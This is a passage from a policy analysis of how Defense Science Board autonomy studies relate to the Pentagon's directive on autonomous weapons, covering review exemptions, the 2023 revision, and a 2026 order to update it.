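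Suppose the Army had proposed a new battery of this kind in 2013 to protect an air base. If the crew approved every shot, the battery would be semi-autonomous and would go through ordinary acquisition. In automatic mode, it would select targets and fire at them itself while the crew watched, ready to stop it. That would make it a human-supervised autonomous weapon, which normally needs senior review.

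The exemption for defensive weapons would then apply, so the battery would need no senior review. The base has people on it, the defense is static, and it is meant to stop attacks too fast or too numerous for a human crew. The exemption forbids selecting people as targets, but an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. In his annotated guide to the revised directive, Scharre gives aircraft as an example of a permitted target and writes that the new wording kept the substance of the old.

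The battery would lose the exemption if it guarded an unstaffed radar site, because the 2012 directive required people on the spot. Scharre explains that this gave them physical control, so they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A battery guarding a moving column would be harder to classify, because the exemption covers static defense of installations and onboard defense of crewed vehicles, and guarding a column is neither.

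So the Army could have fielded an automatic battery capable of repeating the 2003 accidents without sending it to the three senior officials. Protection against a repeat would have come from the general rules on testing, interfaces and training, which are also the rules that most resemble the Board's advice. But in its 2018 working paper, the government linked the rules on interfaces and training to studies of the Patriot accidents, which the drafters could have read without the task force's help. The paper appeared six years after the directive, so it isn't a record of the drafting, but it is stronger evidence that the drafters used Patriot research than any available evidence that they used the Board's advice.

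### Where the report was taken up

The Board's report clearly influenced the department's research planners. In March 2015 Jon Bornstein led the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinated autonomy research across the services and defense agencies. His *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), presented at an industry conference that month, introduced the subject with a slide on the 2012 report. The slide repeated the Board's definition of autonomy almost word for word and listed three recommendations: the three-part framework, the separation of autonomy software from vehicles, and new test techniques. The line at the bottom, that neither the soldier nor the machine "is truly autonomous", is close to the task force's remark that there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

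Bornstein also used the Board's language after the opening slide, describing one of the community's four research areas as developing test techniques that "focus on the unique challenges of autonomy". Some people were involved in both the Board's study and the community's work. Alan Schultz of the Naval Research Laboratory briefed the task force on artificial intelligence, and by 2015 he was helping to lead the research area on how people and machines work together. The Office of Naval Research also briefed the task force on its Science of Autonomy program, which Bornstein presented as part of the community's portfolio.

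A named citation, repeated wording and shared personnel are much stronger evidence of influence than the general similarities between the report and the directive. They do not show that the Board caused the $149 million in spending in the 2015 budget request, since some of this research was under way before the report appeared. The planners were also selective, as Bornstein's summary of the Board's advice left out the call to abandon levels of autonomy, and his four research areas were organized by type of technology rather than by the framework's three views.

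## The 2016 study, the 2023 revision and the rewrite ordered in 2026

The acquisition under secretary commissioned the Board's next autonomy study in November 2014. Ruth David and Paul Nielsen led it, and one of its two executive secretaries was Jon Bornstein, whose 2015 roadmap drew on the Board's 2012 advice. The task of the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), much like that of the earlier study, was to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems that stood in the way of greater use of autonomy in war. Micah Zenko called the study long-awaited in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*. The Board finished gathering information in August 2015, and C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reported the study's release a year later, on 24 August 2016.

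This time the Board heard from people who knew the directive well. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting, briefed the study in February 2015. Frank Kendall, then one of the three reviewing officials, and Deputy Secretary Bob Work briefed it in March. The study's members included both co-chairs of the 2012 task force and James N. Miller Jr., who had headed the policy office when it produced the directive. This documented contact began more than two years after the directive came out, so it could have brought the directive's ideas to the Board but could not have shaped the 2012 text.

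### The case for moving faster

The Board defined autonomy more narrowly than in 2012, when it counted any capability that people delegated to a machine. It now classed systems that follow fixed rules as automated, not autonomous. An autonomous system had to compose courses of action and choose between them, using its own knowledge of the situation. The Board also separated "autonomy in motion", meaning robots and vehicles, from "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans or advises.

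The Defense Science Board argued for urgency mostly because companies were improving the underlying technology faster than the Pentagon was, and anybody could buy the results. Its example was a $400 drone on the Chinese website Alibaba that came with autonomous flight control and a thermal sensor. The department had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, 40 percent of its fleet, but people still operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems by remote control. The Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, but admitted that this was difficult to quantify.

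The 2016 study made 26 recommendations. Eleven concerned how the department designs, buys, tests and staffs autonomous systems, and the Board considered these far more important than any single program. Ten proposed demonstration projects, and five set harder research problems. One of these problems was to speed up air attack planning, which could take 40 to 50 people 12 hours. The Board wanted software to help produce a new plan within an hour.

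One demonstration was of a plainly lethal weapon. The Navy and DARPA would spend an estimated $60 million over three years on an experimental minefield of armed undersea vehicles. A very large unmanned submarine would travel to the area and release smaller torpedoes, which would recognize enemy ships from their sounds and radio emissions, move toward them and set off simulated charges.

The proposal did not mention senior review, and it was unclear whether a real version would have needed it. A torpedo that chooses which ship to attack fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive excludes mines, and the Board described these torpedoes as intelligent mines. The experiment could have gone ahead without senior review, which is required only before formal development and before fielding.

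### What makes a machine trustworthy

The 2012 task force had found that operators distrusted their machines. In 2016 the Board made trust the main condition for wider adoption. It aimed to match people's trust in a system to what the system can do, because too much trust leads to misuse just as too little does.

That requires more than competence and reliability. The Defense Science Board wanted people to be able to observe what a system is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect or stop it in time. It also wanted them to be able to read a permanent record of the reasoning behind the system's actions afterwards. And it wanted the system to detect when it has left the conditions its designers planned for, for instance because an enemy is feeding it false GPS signals.

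People and machines also need to work toward the same goal. The Board cited airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew tried to stay on the approach path while the flight computer carried out a go-around, the maneuver for abandoning a landing. Better training helps, but the Board thought future machines might also need a way to recognize what their operators were trying to achieve.

The directive provided for human supervisors who could halt an attack. The Board described a person "on the loop" who could also permit a machine to act outside its design limits when an opportunity arose.

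The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* objected that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth. The Board did warn repeatedly of "high-regret" outcomes, and it recommended using red teams (groups that attack a system as an enemy would) to find failures at every stage of development. But it did not work through how a serious failure might unfold, a notable gap because the study proposed a lethal minefield.

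### Testing software that learns

The 2016 study's most original advice was about software that changes with experience. The 2012 task force had already criticized scripted tests, and they suit this kind of software even less well because it may behave differently a month after passing, or give a better answer than the one testers expected.

The Defense Science Board therefore told the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to create a new approach in which testing continues for as long as the system is in use. Testers would first run thousands of simulated cases and measure performance statistically. They would then try the real system in extreme cases to check that it behaved as the model predicted. This conflicted with the department's firm separation of development tests from operational trials, which the Board thought ill suited to software released in small increments.

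The Board suggested starting with logistics, where mistakes are easier to spot. An experienced planner who has the stock list and a customer's order can quickly judge whether the software's delivery plan is any good. The Board hoped to apply the lessons to harder uses, but it is not obvious how well they would transfer. The Board itself warned that an adversary could "mis-train" a fielded system by staging misleading situations for it to learn from, and an enemy has little chance to corrupt a warehouse test that way.

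### How the Board read the directive

The Board discussed the directive over about two pages and approved of it. The Board correctly explained that the policy did not prohibit developing lethal autonomous weapons but subjected their development to much more rigorous review. This explanation was clearer than those some senior officers gave years later.

Its summary of supervised weapons was less accurate. The Defense Science Board wrote that operators could step in and end an engagement "with the exception of time-critical attacks on platforms or installations". The directive treats such attacks as a reason to exempt a supervised weapon from senior review, but the operator must still be able to stop the weapon, because that power is part of the definition of a supervised weapon.

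None of the Board's 26 recommendations was to change the directive. The Board wrote that faster adoption depended on shifting the "underlying policy, legal, and cultural framework", but it followed this with advice on public relations rather than a proposal for looser rules. It feared that opposition to killer robots would spread to harmless systems, so it wanted every autonomous program to have a communications plan. It recommended using the Army's experience of explaining the destruction of its chemical weapons to the public as a model.

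### The 2023 revision

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new version of the directive on 25 January 2023. It kept the three categories of weapon, the two-stage senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Scharre thought that changing the phrase would have been very significant, since American diplomats had built their position at the UN talks around it. His line-by-line comparison and the Department of Defense text show these main changes:

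| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman at both stages, joined by the research under secretary before development and the acquisition under secretary before fielding |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
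| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks; a model of tank does not count |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons located with the people they protect | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on when a new review is needed | New review if the changes take it outside what the reviewers approved |
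| Software checks after changes | Regression tests | Best available methods |
| Waiver of review | The three reviewers request it together | Any one reviewer can request it |

Several of these changes repaired gaps in the old procedure. Programs now send review requests to the policy office, and must record why a weapon does not need review. A permanent Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises programs and supports the senior officials, but does not make the decision. The row on modified weapons partly settles the old question of whether retraining a weapon's software requires a new senior review. A small update would not, but a substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment could.

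Scharre thought the most significant clarification was the definition of a specific target group, because it helps distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. Under the new wording, an operator who orders a missile to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a specific group, so a missile that then chooses among such tanks is autonomous.

Other changes relaxed the rules. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, rather than "ensure" it. Under the definition of failure, minimizing risk means reducing it to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The Patriot battery guarding a moving column, which was hard to classify in 2012, now appears to qualify for exemption as networked defense of crewed vehicles. Breaking Defense pointed out that a networked weapon might keep firing after the network failed, with no supervisor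 on site. That could save lives during a missile attack, but it could also cause accidents like the Patriot ones in 2003.

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is even broader, because it is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depended on the word "defending". He argued that a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and could use it if the robot wandered near enemy tanks. The exemption only allows these weapons to target equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

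The revision also dropped the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start choosing targets after losing its communications link. This probably matters less than it seems, because a weapon designed to choose targets once it loses contact has an autonomous mode, and under the new text no weapon with such a mode qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption.

### Why the department revised it

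Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven its release. The department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Breaking Defense quoted him describing the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

The deadline explains the revision's timing better than its content, since the department could have reissued the old text with new job titles. Horowitz gave two further reasons in Breaking Defense's report on the day of release. He wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive in the same way, and he wanted it to include the artificial intelligence policies the department had adopted since 2012.

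The 2023 revision kept the basic policy, but a service that wanted to put an automatic defensive gun on an uncrewed ship no longer needed senior approval. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure signaled to program managers that they could go ahead. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots drew a similar conclusion, telling Breaking Defense that this was "not a policy of self-restraint".

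### Looking for the Board in the new text

Several changes in the revised directive resemble the Defense Science Board's advice, though neither the body of the directive nor Scharre's commentary mentions the Board.

The revision again matches the Board's recommendations most closely on testing. It requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, further tests when its design or surroundings change, and simulation wherever feasible, all of which the Board had recommended in 2016. The Board had also criticized exhaustive regression testing in both of its studies, and the revision replaced the old regression test with the best methods available. Scharre attributed these changes to the brittleness of AI, the pace of the technology and the department's growing experience of testing. The revision has no separate rule for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, the problem the Board had stressed.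 It requires that engineers be able to reprogram AI quickly on new data so that people can correct the machine's behavior, but this does not address software that alters itself.

A small addition to the directive's interface rules resembles the 2012 reference framework. The interface should be understandable, "such as by clearly indicating" which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The framework divided the work in the same way, but as a method for designing the whole system, whereas the directive only offers a display as an example. Engineers who study how people work with machines commonly think in these terms, so the resemblance at most suggests that the directive drew on the framework.

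The working group has a different job from the executive committee that the Board proposed in 2016, which would have brought senior leaders together to find money for autonomous systems and push them into service. The working group prepares paperwork for reviews, and Horowitz described it to Breaking Defense as "good governance". Its members must be regular federal employees or serving military personnel, which rules out advisers brought in from companies and universities.

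The new directive also requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, much as the Board had wanted machines to record their reasoning. The department's AI ethical principles are a closer source. Scharre noted that the directive's language follows these principles, one of which calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies".

Those principles can be traced to their source. The Department of Defense printed all five (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) in the directive and cited the memorandum of 21 February 2020 in which the Secretary of Defense adopted them. A different advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, had recommended principles under the same five names in October 2019. The directive does not name that committee either, but the committee's advice reached the binding text through the Secretary's memorandum, and Horowitz confirmed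 that including the AI policies was part of the motivation. Neither of the Defense Science Board's studies has a comparable documented link to the directive.

### The 2026 order

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive. The department must then review it every year instead of every ten years. The memorandum gives the Defense Science Board no role in the update or the reviews.

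The memorandum does not list the changes the President wanted. The update must fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The policy also bars companies from retaining the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, many saw the memorandum's provisions on contractors as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

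Speed and assurance were also the two themes of the Board's 2016 study, and the memorandum orders standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. But these ideas were common in Washington by 2026, and the similarity is too general to suggest that the memorandum drew on the study.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that speed would take priority over careful review. In a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that if an American weapon killed people in a country that hosts US forces, that country might withdraw the use of its bases or airspace. This would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

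Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including whether the department had assessed this threat and whether it had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. The memorandum revoked some Biden-era restrictions on AI, as CFR noted, but it did not change the directive, so he was warning about what the update might do. The mechanism he described is plausible and close to the Board's 2016 warning that enemies could mis-train a system.

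Others wanted the update to tighten the definitions. Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the directive does not show how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group. He suggested that its examples might imply that "any armored vehicle" is too broad. The 2023 text is firmer, expressly ruling out a general class of targets. His objection is stronger for groups that change after the operator chooses them, such as a tank formation that scatters.

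Tan also questioned whether a policy about weapons still covers the important decisions. AI agents may sort intelligence, propose targets and draft a plan of attack before anyone launches a missile. If an officer approves each target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous, however much of the work the software did. The Board called this kind of software "autonomy at rest" and had encouraged the department to use it for planning air attacks. The directive's definitions hardly cover it, because they begin once a weapon is activated.

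The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was still no public report of a new directive, although the department was reorganizing around autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for establishing a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.
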